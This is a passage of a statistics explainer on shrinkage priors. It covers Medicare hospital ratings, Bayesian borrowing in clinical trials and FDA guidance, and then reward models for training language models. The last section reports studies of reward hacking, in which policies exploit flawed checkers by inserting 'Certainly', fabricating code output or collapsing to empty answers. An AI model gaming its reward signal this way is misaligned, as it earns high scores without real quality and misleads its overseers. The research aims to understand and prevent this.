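Both sides agree that a hospital's volume should not affect the number of deaths expected among its patients. If it did, Medicare would compare small hospitals with other small hospitals, and a poor one could look acceptable because its peers were poor too. They disagree about whether volume should affect the value towards which Medicare shrinks the hospital's own result.

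One objection to a volume-based centre is that it would be unfair to good small hospitals, because it would pull their estimates towards those of worse hospitals. But a national centre is also unfair, because it makes bad small hospitals look average. Ash and colleagues suggest adding other characteristics that might distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones, but they report that Silber's team found further characteristics changed the centre little once volume was in the model.

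Volume may also be a result of quality. If doctors stop referring patients to a hospital with a bad record, its volume falls. This matters to anyone who wants to improve care by closing small units, because the low volume may not have caused the deaths. It matters less for prediction, since low volume predicts higher mortality in either case. The committee suggested using the number of beds, or volume from earlier years, to reduce the problem. George and colleagues used bed counts from 2008, before their study period began, and still found a strong association with mortality.

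The strongest objection is that low volume may be a sign of poor risk adjustment. Medicare's records come largely from billing claims, which are a poor record of how sick patients are. If small hospitals receive patients who are sicker than the records show, shrinking scores toward a volume-based centre would penalize the hospitals for it. George and colleagues accept that matching cannot rule this out, because it uses the same records. Their test shows that Medicare's model mispredicted deaths at small hospitals, but not how many of those deaths better care would have prevented.

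The pattern is not limited to heart attacks. In *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010) found lower mortality at higher-volume hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They had data on more than 700,000 admissions for each condition. Unrecorded differences in how ill patients were could still contribute to all three results.

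The committee neither endorsed nor rejected the use of volume, and asked for further study. Including volume seems well justified when the scores help patients choose a hospital, because patients need to know their risk whatever its cause. The objection about unrecorded severity is stronger when the scores are used to penalise hospitals. The committee distinguished these purposes and said that Medicare had asked it only about comparing hospitals with a national standard.

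The proposal was still under discussion in 2020, when *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association* compared Medicare's star ratings with ratings that used volume-based centres. The two sets agreed well except for the lowest-volume hospitals, which are the ones the dispute is about. Medicare has changed its rating methods, so these criticisms apply to the model it used in the 2010s, and anyone relying on a current rating should check that year's method.

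Reward-model designers must similarly choose whether the value that scores are shrunk toward should depend on the number of labels. Users who dislike a system's answers may stop rating them, so few ratings could be a sign of dissatisfaction. A designer who uses the number of labels this way should check whether it reflects dissatisfaction or something else, such as how recently people joined.

### Testing whether one hospital is unusual

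Estimating a hospital's mortality and deciding whether the hospital is unusual are separate tasks. Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, compare three tests that people use for the second task. Here y is the hospital's observed rate, m the national average, V the variance due to chance and τ the standard deviation of true rates:

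- **Chance only:** divide y − m by √V, which assumes that all hospitals are equally good.
- **Chance plus ordinary differences:** divide y − m by √(V + τ²), which asks whether the hospital fits the distribution of the others.
- **Above average:** calculate the probability that the hospital's true rate is higher than m, given its data and the prior.

The next table applies them to two hospitals, again with a national rate of 15% and a τ of 2 points.

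| | 10 patients, 30% died | 2,000 patients, 17% died |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken rate | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Chance only | 1.3 standard deviations | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Chance plus ordinary differences | 1.3 standard deviations | 0.9 standard deviations |
| Probability of being above average | 59% | 99% |

The large hospital is almost certainly worse than average, but so are nearly half the country's hospitals, and a rate of 17% is well within the normal range. An overseer who flags hospitals with a high probability of having an above-average rate will mostly flag large ones, because only they have enough patients to make the probability high. Ohlssen, Sharples and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *A hierarchical modelling framework for identifying unusual performance in health care providers*, also see little point in testing whether a provider is above or below average under a model in which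 true rates vary between providers.

Jones and Spiegelhalter show the difference on real data. Rates of *Clostridium difficile* infection varied widely between 163 English hospital trusts. The test for above-average rates flagged almost the same trusts as the test that assumed all trusts were equally good, while the test that allowed for ordinary differences accepted the vast majority. Among 37 heart-surgery hospitals in New York, where true mortality rates varied little, the above-average test was less sensitive and missed a hospital with unusually low mortality that the other two tests flagged.

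The right test depends on its purpose. Ash and colleagues suggested basing readmission penalties on the probability that a hospital's true rate exceeds its expected rate. This suits a law that penalises every hospital above its expected rate, as the American readmissions law did, but it would be a poor way to choose which hospitals to investigate.

A suspect hospital can distort the estimate of ordinary differences between hospitals if its own data are included. A very bad hospital raises both the estimated average and the estimated spread, which makes it look less unusual. Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend Winsorisation, which pulls extreme values inwards before estimating the spread. A more direct solution is to refit the prior without the suspect hospital and test the hospital against that prior. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007) consider this kind of cross-validation in *Identifying Outliers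 in Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, and Ash and colleagues recommend leave-one-out checks for influential hospitals.

Leaving a suspect case out of the mean and standard deviation makes the most difference when there are few cases. Suppose a designer measures the average strictness of ten raters, and nine of the averages have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The tenth rater is 20 points stricter than the mean of the other nine. With all ten raters in the calculation, the standard deviation rises to 7.5 and the strict rater is only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. Compared with the other nine alone, the strict rater is 4.8 standard deviations away. When all ten values are included, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags raters at three standard deviations would never flag anyone.

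Removing one hospital out of thousands hardly changes the prior. It would not have exposed Medicare's error, because hundreds of other small hospitals with the same problem would have remained and the centre would still have come mostly from larger ones. It also would not help much with the ten-patient hospital whose true mortality is 25%. That hospital's observed rate is, on average, only 0.9 standard deviations above the national rate, so any test strict enough to avoid flagging ordinary hospitals will usually miss it.

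## Controlling false conclusions when clinical trials borrow earlier data

Medicare's model estimated a rate for each hospital, but a clinical trial usually has to end in a decision about whether a treatment works. Statisticians judge a trial design by its false-positive rate (or type I error rate), which is the chance that a useless treatment passes, and its power, which is the chance that a treatment with a given benefit passes. A prior that is centred too high raises both probabilities.

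Trials borrow earlier data when new patients are hard to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) notes that companies have proposed priors based on earlier data most often for children and for rare diseases. In two diabetes programmes, for example, supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed from trials in adults, because the disease works similarly in both.

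### A worked false-positive rate

Suppose a trial measures improvement in 100 patients, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1, so the average has a standard error of 0.1. Without a prior, the treatment passes a one-sided 5% test if the average improvement is above 1.645 × 0.1, or about 0.165.

Now add a prior with centre m that is worth 100 patients. The estimate becomes the midpoint between the new average and m, and its standard deviation is 1/√200, or 0.071. The treatment passes if the probability of a benefit is above 95%, which requires

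(new average + m) / 2 > 1.645 × 0.071 = 0.116

or, rearranged, a new average above 0.233 − m.

If the treatment does nothing and the prior is right, m is zero. The new average then has to be at least 2.33 standard errors above zero, which happens in 1% of trials. If m is 0.2, the new average only has to exceed 0.033, and a useless treatment passes 37% of the time.

A useless treatment would average 0.2 or more by chance in only about 2% of earlier trials with 100 patients. But companies tend to run a new trial because the earlier one looked promising. If they run one only when the earlier result was significant at the 5% level, about 40% of the useless treatments that reach the new trial will pass it.

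A check for prior-data conflict would not catch these mistakes. With m at 0.2, the prior predicts a new average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so an average of zero is only 1.4 standard deviations away. A rule that flags gaps of more than two standard deviations would flag about 20% of trials of a useless treatment. It would flag almost none of the trials that pass, because a useless treatment passes when its new average happens to be close to the prior mean.

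### Power priors, meta-analytic priors and robust mixtures

A power prior counts each earlier patient as a fixed fraction of a new one, as Pershin and colleagues did with synthetic labels. The fraction stays the same regardless of the new patients' results. The name comes from raising the earlier data's contribution to a power between 0 and 1.

A meta-analytic prior combines several earlier trials and discounts them according to how much they differ. Suppose there are four earlier trials of 100 patients each, and true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each trial's average has a variance of 0.01 from sampling and 0.01 from differences between trials, so the mean of the four has a variance of 0.02/4 = 0.005. The new trial's true effect also differs from the overall mean, which adds 0.01. The prior's variance is therefore 0.015, and the 400 earlier patients count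 as 1/0.015, or about 67. Even with unlimited earlier trials, the prior would count as no more than 100 patients, which is again σ²/τ².

Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust version in 2014 that mixes the informative prior with a vague one. The designer gives each part a starting weight, and the FDA interprets the informative part's weight as the probability that the earlier data apply. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of whichever part better predicted the new average. Designers can use the same kind of prior in a reward model.

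In the worked example, suppose the vague part is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each part starts with a weight of one half. If the earlier average was 0.5 and the new one is zero, the informative part's weight falls to about 1%. If the earlier average was 0.2 instead, the weight rises to 72%, because the vague part spreads its probability so widely that the informative part still predicts the new average better, even though its centre is wrong.

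The table applies these priors to an earlier trial of 100 patients. The middle columns concern a useless treatment.

| Use of the earlier data | False positives if the earlier average was 0 | If it was 0.2 | If it was 0.5 | Power if the earlier average and true effect are both 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| Power prior, half weight | 2% | 16% | 69% | 84% |
| Robust mixture | 2% | 20% | 7% | 87% |
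| Full weight | 1% | 37% | Over 99% | 95% |

The robust mixture protects well against a badly wrong prior. But when the prior is only moderately wrong, it lets through more useless treatments than the half-weight power prior does, because 100 new patients are too few to reveal the conflict between the prior and the new data.

### Why the gain in power disappears

Each row of the table corresponds to a cutoff that the new average must exceed. If the earlier average was 0.2, the cutoff is 0.165 with no borrowing, 0.101 with the power prior, 0.086 with the robust mixture and 0.033 with full weight. A lower cutoff increases both power and false positives. With full weight, bringing the false-positive rate back to 5% would require a 99.5% probability of benefit instead of 95%. That moves the cutoff back to 0.165 and the power back to 64%, so the trial gains nothing from the earlier patients.

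Annette Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved a general version in 2020. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) summarises the result as showing that borrowing cannot raise power without raising the maximum false-positive rate, even if the method discounts conflicting data. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) therefore compares a borrowing method with an ordinary test that has the same false-positive rate. In the worked example, an ordinary test with a 37% false-positive rate also has 95% power.

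The proof assumes that a uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning one test with the highest power for every possible size of benefit. Such a test exists for the simple comparison of an average with zero, but not for some more complicated designs.

The proof also treats the earlier data as fixed. If we instead imagine repeating both trials, with the same true treatment effect in each, full borrowing is equivalent to a single trial of 200 patients, with a 5% false-positive rate and 88% power. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that the proof does not average over repeats of the earlier trial because borrowing from an external source means taking its results as given. This seems the right choice when a company has chosen an earlier trial because it went well.

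### The case against a fixed error rate

Defenders of borrowing accept the mathematics but reject the requirement that the false-positive rate stay within its limit whatever the truth is. In its guidance, FDA advises against using that rate to measure how much a trial borrows. The agency considers it "philosophically inconsistent" to assume that the earlier data are relevant and then judge the prior by what happens when there is no effect. It also notes that methods like the robust mixture borrow less when the new results are close to zero. The table supports this argument for an earlier average of 0.5, but much less for one of 0.2.

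An alternative is to measure the share of passing treatments that do nothing. The next table covers 1,000 treatments whose earlier trials all showed an average effect of 0.2. Each treatment either does nothing or has a true effect of 0.2.

| Useless treatments among the 1,000 | Pass without borrowing | Pass with full borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 575 effective, 5 useless | 858 effective, 37 useless |
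| 500 | 319 effective, 25 useless | 476 effective, 186 useless |

If 100 are useless, borrowing gets an additional 283 effective treatments and 32 useless ones approved, a trade many patients would welcome. If 500 are useless, 28% of the treatments approved with borrowing do not work, compared with 7% without it. So the argument depends on how often promising earlier results mislead, which we cannot learn from the new trial.

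The guidance allows companies to calibrate a Bayesian trial to the usual false-positive rate, to rely directly on the probability of benefit, or to weigh the harms of each kind of mistake. It describes calibration as suitable mainly for trials that do not combine several sources of information. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary by a supporter of Bayesian methods, calls it unfortunate that calibration is listed first and describes the advice on weighing harms as welcome but too general.

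Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* that false-positive rates still matter because the prior may be wrong. They propose borrowing fully until the rate reaches a stated cap. With a cap of 10%, the worked example would have 76% power. With a cap at the ordinary 5%, power could never exceed that of the ordinary test. The designer has to state how much extra risk the saving is worth, which is easier to review than the weights in a mixture.

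### Borrowing patients who did not get the treatment

Many trials borrow earlier data only for the control group, the patients who receive a placebo or the existing treatment. This can still bias the result, even though the prior includes no assumptions about the new treatment. If today's control patients do better than the earlier ones did, the borrowed data lower the estimated control average and make the new treatment look better.

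Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and borrows 100 earlier controls at full weight. The treatment has no effect, and the test is designed for a 5% false-positive rate.

| How much better today's controls do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 49% |
| 1 | Over 99% |

Calderazzo and colleagues note that the rate can approach 100%, and that no fixed change to the pass mark prevents this unless the designer can put a bound on how far the controls may have drifted. A team that compares new ratings of a policy with last year's ratings of its predecessor runs the same risk, because raters may have become more generous in the meantime.

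### Rebyota, an approval that depended on borrowing

Rebyota is a preparation of gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. Its developer planned two placebo-controlled trials of about 300 patients each, but recruitment was slow after FDA allowed doctors to give similar transplants outside trials. According to the FDA briefing document, the company then proposed a single phase 3 trial that would borrow data from an earlier phase 2 trial. FDA agreed that the trials were similar enough for a hierarchical model, which borrows more when the trials' results agree more closely.

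Success meant no recurrence within eight weeks. The row for simple pooling adds the patients together without any discount.

| | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, one dose | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) | 20 points |
| Phase 3 alone | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) | 9 points |
| Phase 3 with borrowing | 71% | 57% | 13 points |
| Simple pooling | 151 of 216 (70%) | 72 of 128 (56%) | 14 points |

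The phase 3 difference has a p-value of about 0.08 by an ordinary one-sided test, which would normally count as a failure. With earlier data borrowed, the probability that Rebyota beat placebo was 99.1%. FDA and the company had agreed that a probability above about 97.5% would count as one successful trial and one above about 99.93% as two, so Rebyota's result counted as one.

Most of the change came from the placebo group. Its success rate was 18 points higher in phase 3 than in phase 2, a gap of about two standard errors. Yet the model's estimate of that rate, 57%, is nearly as low as simple pooling would give. The phase 2 trial generally required at least two earlier recurrences and the phase 3 trial required only one, which may explain part of the gap. A model meant to borrow less from conflicting data can still borrow heavily when both trials are small.

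During its review, the FDA asked the company to align the two trials' definitions of who counted as a patient. The company's original analysis had given 98.6% and led to the same conclusion, which eases the usual concern about changing an analysis after the results are known.

FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022) record a vote of 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness. Some members doubted that the result was statistically robust, while others found it persuasive given the seriousness of the disease and the difficulty of recruiting patients. Wang's *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2022) then recommended approval, and the FDA approved Rebyota that year. The decision may well have been right, since the results of both trials favoured Rebyota, but the phase 3 trial would not have met the usual standard without the data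 from earlier patients.

### Small patient subgroups

A trial can also borrow information between groups of its own patients. A basket trial gives one drug to people with several diseases, often cancers that share a mutation. As *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* explains, each group is usually too small to test alone, so statisticians assume that the effects are exchangeable and shrink their estimates towards each other.

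The analysis then has to estimate how much to borrow using data from only a handful of groups. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn warned in 2013 that so few groups contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. For example, suppose a drug trial covers five tumour types with about 20 patients each, so every observed response rate has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. The drug works in four types, where 40% of patients respond, but has no effect in the fifth, where 20% respond with or without it.

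The usual estimate of τ² will be zero or less in about 27% of such trials, as it was with 20 kinds of reply. All five types then get the same estimate, about 36% on average, and the drug nearly always passes in the type where it does not work. These trials alone produce a false-positive rate of about 26% for that type, against a target of 5%. With 50 types in the same proportions, the estimate would be zero or less only about 1% of the time.

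The opposite mistake is also common. If all five types had the same true response rate, the estimated τ² would still be above zero in 41% of trials, and the designer would borrow less than they should. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids an estimate of exactly zero by giving τ its own prior, but with only five groups, that prior largely determines how much the trial borrows.

Simulations in *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* found smaller errors. The researchers set the pass mark so that the false positive rate would be 10% if the drug worked in none of the groups. When the drug worked in some groups, the false positive rate in the original groups rose by up to 5.4 percentage points. A stricter pass mark, chosen to account for several patterns of success, kept the rate in those groups at or below 10%. But it reduced power in a newly added group of 14 patients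 by up to 26.6%, while the looser pass mark reduced it by up to 18.6%.

The proof that borrowing cannot raise power does not apply to basket trials, because no single test is best for every pattern of effects across the groups. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* therefore considers it reasonable to choose the patterns that matter most and tune the borrowing to them. It also warns that most borrowing methods are not designed to control false positives, so a trial that needs strict control may do better with a standard procedure for testing several hypotheses.

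### What the FDA asks of a prior

The guidance dates from January 2026 and is not binding. Calderazzo and colleagues still described it as a draft in July 2026. Companies that want to borrow would have to explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible and why the earlier data are relevant. FDA also asks them to:

1. Set the rules for choosing sources before searching for them, and explain every exclusion.
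2. Include evidence that counts against the treatment.
3. State how many patients the prior is worth across the plausible range of results.
4. Simulate the trial with the prior wrong by various amounts, including the case of no effect.
5. Repeat the final analysis with other reasonable priors and report any conflict between the prior and the new data.

The rules on choosing sources address the problem of promising earlier trials, which no discounting formula can solve. The FDA adds that it can help to settle the details of the borrowing before anyone involved has seen the earlier results.

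The guidance also warns that large adult trials can settle the result of a trial in children before it starts. Suppose 1,000 adults improved by an average of 0.2 and count at full weight alongside 100 children. Under the 95% rule, the treatment passes unless the children get worse by an average of at least 1.45, which is more than 14 standard errors below zero. Labels test a reward model only if some plausible set of them could change the decision to approve it, and anyone making that decision can check this with the same calculation before buying labels.

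A tipping-point analysis finds the smallest starting weight on the earlier data that would let the treatment pass. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes this analysis for subgroups. In the worked example, suppose the new average is 0.12, which fails the ordinary test, and the earlier average was 0.2. Under the robust mixture, the treatment passes if the informative part starts with a weight of at least 22%. Reviewers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it should be above 22%.

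*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that industry groups want FDA to state more clearly in the final guidance when it will insist on the usual false-positive rate. Some also fear that the paperwork will discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked FDA not to treat children as a single group, because adult data may be relevant to a teenager but much less relevant to a small child.

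## Training a policy on the shrunken reward

A clinical trial uses its estimate once, to pass or fail a treatment, but policy training uses a reward model's scores thousands of times. Each time, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

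In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the problem systematically, using one "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels and then optimised against those. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues used a similar set-up in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). After long training, one of their policy's answers degenerated into phrases like "quality and quality and ensure". The reward model used in training gave this answer a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

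Shrinkage reduces variance but adds bias, so a designer needs to know which does more harm in training. The sampling error in a fitted reward model is fixed, so it does not average out over thousands of training steps. Suppose length has no effect on quality, and the designer has 100 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer. In about one such dataset in 20, raters will by chance prefer one length at least 60% of the time. If they prefer the longer answers 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model scores those answers 0.4 points higher, and the policy can exploit that gap just as it would exploit a prior that favours length.

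### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 2.5 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average only half of that lead, about 1.25 points, is true quality.

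A perfect reward model would have picked an answer worth 1.77. The policy would have to generate about 100 answers for the flawed model to pick one as good.

In one selection, this loss depends on the total size of the error among answers to the same prompt, whatever the source. The reward model could add a random number to each score, reproduce chance errors in its training labels, or give higher scores to a formal tone that has nothing to do with quality. If a prior halves the error's variance, the chosen answer is worth 1.44 instead of 1.25, even if all the remaining error is bias.

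### When training repeats

Now suppose the policy learns from each selection, so that after every round its average answer matches the average of the chosen ones and its answers vary as much as before. Quality rises by 1.25 per round. If the error is a new random number each time, nothing else changes, because the policy cannot learn to raise it. If the error is a preference for formality, formality also rises by 1.25 per round.

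A feature that is harmless in small amounts may do damage in large ones. The table is based on the assumptions that formality reduces true quality by a tenth of the square of formality and that the reward model does not include this reduction.

| Rounds of training | Average score, preference for formality | True quality, preference for formality | True quality, new random error each time |
|---|---|---|---|
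| 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 30 | −7.5 | 15 |

With a preference for formality, quality peaks after four rounds and is back where it started after eight, while the score rises steadily throughout.

If a team trains against one fitted reward model from start to finish, a preference for formality that comes from sampling error does as much damage as one that comes from a prior. If the team refits the reward model on fresh labels every round, the sampling errors differ between rounds and partly cancel out, but the prior's bias points the same way each time unless w rises. A team therefore has reason to worry more about bias than about variance of the same size if it keeps buying labels, but little reason to if it buys a single batch.

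### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could add known errors to the checker and still measure true accuracy. Each model trained for 500 steps, with four answers per question and rewards of 0 or 1.

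They call an error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its chance depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a word in the answer. By this definition, the sampling error of a fitted reward model is systematic too.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen, correct at first attempt | OLMo, correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
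| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right. Random errors delayed learning but did not stop it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a quantity J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the paper's model, accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if J is negative, and the size of J affects only the speed. Both random errors in the table have a J of 0.5.

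The delay can still matter. According to their equations, the share of wrong answers late in training falls with the inverse square of the number of steps if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only with the inverse of the number of steps if it sometimes does. Cutting the share to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many steps when the checker sometimes rejects right answers, and about three times as many when it never does. This may be why OLMo reached only 80% when the checker rejected half of its right answers, although Qwen lost slightly more from wrongly accepted answers.

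Models can also learn to avoid systematic rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still improved, though later.

Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was far more harmful. When the checker accepted answers close to the truth, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The four answers to a question then usually received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the model opened with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, so accuracy again levelled off. When the checker rewarded "python", the model began to write code and make up its output. Training reinforced this habit at the expense of real arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

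Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, each time with a different three-word phrase that the checker always accepted. The result depended largely on how often the model used the phrase before training, and on whether answers containing it were truly better or worse than other answers to the same question. The second property, which they call conditional advantage, is the average normalised score that a perfect checker would give to answers with the phrase.

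| Phrase that the checker accepts | Share of untrained answers that contain it | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Answers containing the last two phrases were equally bad, but only the more common phrase ruined the model. The rarer one faded out because correct answers earned the model more reward before it had learned to use the phrase regularly. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept "python" only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Halving a prior's bias may therefore reduce the damage by much more than half.

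A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much damage its errors did. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse, accepted half the range of wrong answers that a checker accepting both did. Yet it led to worse results, probably because its one-sided error taught the model to overshoot or undershoot.

When a perfect checker was used on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that triggered the error and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

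The results held across three random seeds and broadly held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo. But they depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it.

### Evidence from other checkers

These errors were artificial and the task was narrow, but Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across the 58 studies in their survey. In one study, a language-model judge tended to approve any answer that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

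Policies don't find every error. One study gave judges eight deliberate biases, and the policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. In a study of programming tasks, faulty tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new tasks. The policy did not learn to seek out the faults over 800 steps.

The survey also shows that the effects of random errors can be severe. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so Qwen's tolerance may have made random errors look safer than they are.

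This evidence mainly concerns programs and judges that decide whether an answer is right. The survey did not cover learned preference models, although Gupta and Joshi cite one study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which errors tied to particular features badly degraded a method designed to withstand noise.

Some of the results should carry over to reward models, though probably not the exact accuracies and thresholds, because training with either a checker or a reward model rewards a policy for features that the scorer overrates. A checker's reward cannot exceed 1, so training stalled once nearly every answer received it. Many reward models have no maximum, so a policy can keep adding formality for a little more reward, and performance may decline instead of levelling off. But a biased reward model usually adds a few points for a feature rather than approving every answer that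 has it, so a clearly bad answer can still score below a better one.

To predict how much harm a prior's bias will do, a designer can check the two things that mattered for the phrases: how often the policy already produces the feature that the prior overrates, and whether people find answers with that feature better or worse than the others.

### The optimiser's curse

The case for shrinkage starts from the overestimate in the best-of-16 example, where an answer that scored 2.5 was worth 1.25. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this problem for business decisions. If an executive has three options that are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 too high. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest one favours upward errors.

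The gap narrows when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, put the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. A correct prior removes the overestimate completely, because each shrunken estimate is then the average true value of all the cases that could have produced the same data, and choosing the highest estimate uses only those data. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of this remedy reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

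Correcting the reward estimates may not change the policy's choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains that an optimiser may make a good choice and still overestimate its value. In the example of the 200 kinds of reply with four labels each, suppose the policy adopts the kind with the highest score. That kind's label average is about 31 points above the centre, but its true value is only about 6 points above. Shrinkage lowers the estimate to about 6, and the policy still picks the same kind because every estimate moves the same proportion of the way to the centre.

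Shrinkage does change the choice when some kinds have more labels than others. Suppose 100 kinds have 64 labels each and the other 100 have four each.

| Scores that the policy maximises | Kind that usually wins | Its score above the centre | Its true value above the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label averages | One with four labels | 28 | 6 |
| Shrunken estimates | One with 64 labels | 11 | 11 |

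Without shrinkage, training pushes the policy toward the kinds with the noisiest scores. Shrinkage nearly doubles the real gain. This is a strong argument for using it in reward learning, where labels are usually spread unevenly.

The argument depends on the prior being right. Readers of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) objected that it was unclear which prior to use, and that the remedy might hide old mistakes. Suppose that half of the 200 kinds are long replies, length is irrelevant, all kinds have four labels, and the prior's centre for long replies is 10 points too high. With w at 0.2, 8 of those points remain in the scores, so a long reply almost always wins. It scores about 14 points above the true average, but its true value is only 5.6 above it, compared with 6.1 under a correct prior. The wrong prior therefore loses only half a point on a single choice,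 but a policy that learns from many such choices will write longer and longer replies.

Even a correct prior can become wrong during training. In the formality example, halving every score gives an unbiased forecast of quality for the untrained policy. After eight rounds, the halved scores average 10, but the true quality is zero. The prior described answers in which quality and formality varied equally, and the answers produced by training no longer fit that description.

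### Experiments with priors in policy training

The most direct test of shrinkage is Raj's trial of policy training, but Raj describes it in a single sentence. The policy was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the reward model was built on Llama. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of how much its outputs had changed, reached 1, but the shrunken reward did not. The collapse came early, since by the formula that Yang and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, choosing the best of six answers would move the policy about as far. A separate judge's scores favoured the shrunken reward by 2.16 points.

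It is unclear why shrinkage should have helped. Raj proves that a straight-line correction with a positive slope never changes which answer in a list scores highest, so it would make no difference to best-of-16 selection for a single rater. It would also cancel out in training that subtracts the group's average score and divides by its spread. But Raj used PPO, where the size of the scores can matter. Designers often combine PPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and halving the slope of the reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty. The shrunken reward may therefore have held up partly because it pushed the policy less hard. Since Raj compared it with an uncorrected reward, it is also unclear whether the benefit came from shrinkage specifically or whether any correction would have helped.

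Yang and colleagues instead placed a normal prior on the changes that training makes to the pretrained model, estimated how uncertain each score was, and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. They chose the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. With ordinary scores, the gold model's rating of the chosen answers eventually fell as the number of answers grew, and the penalty considerably reduced this decline. The penalty goes further than shrinkage because it lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers below the best estimate of their quality.

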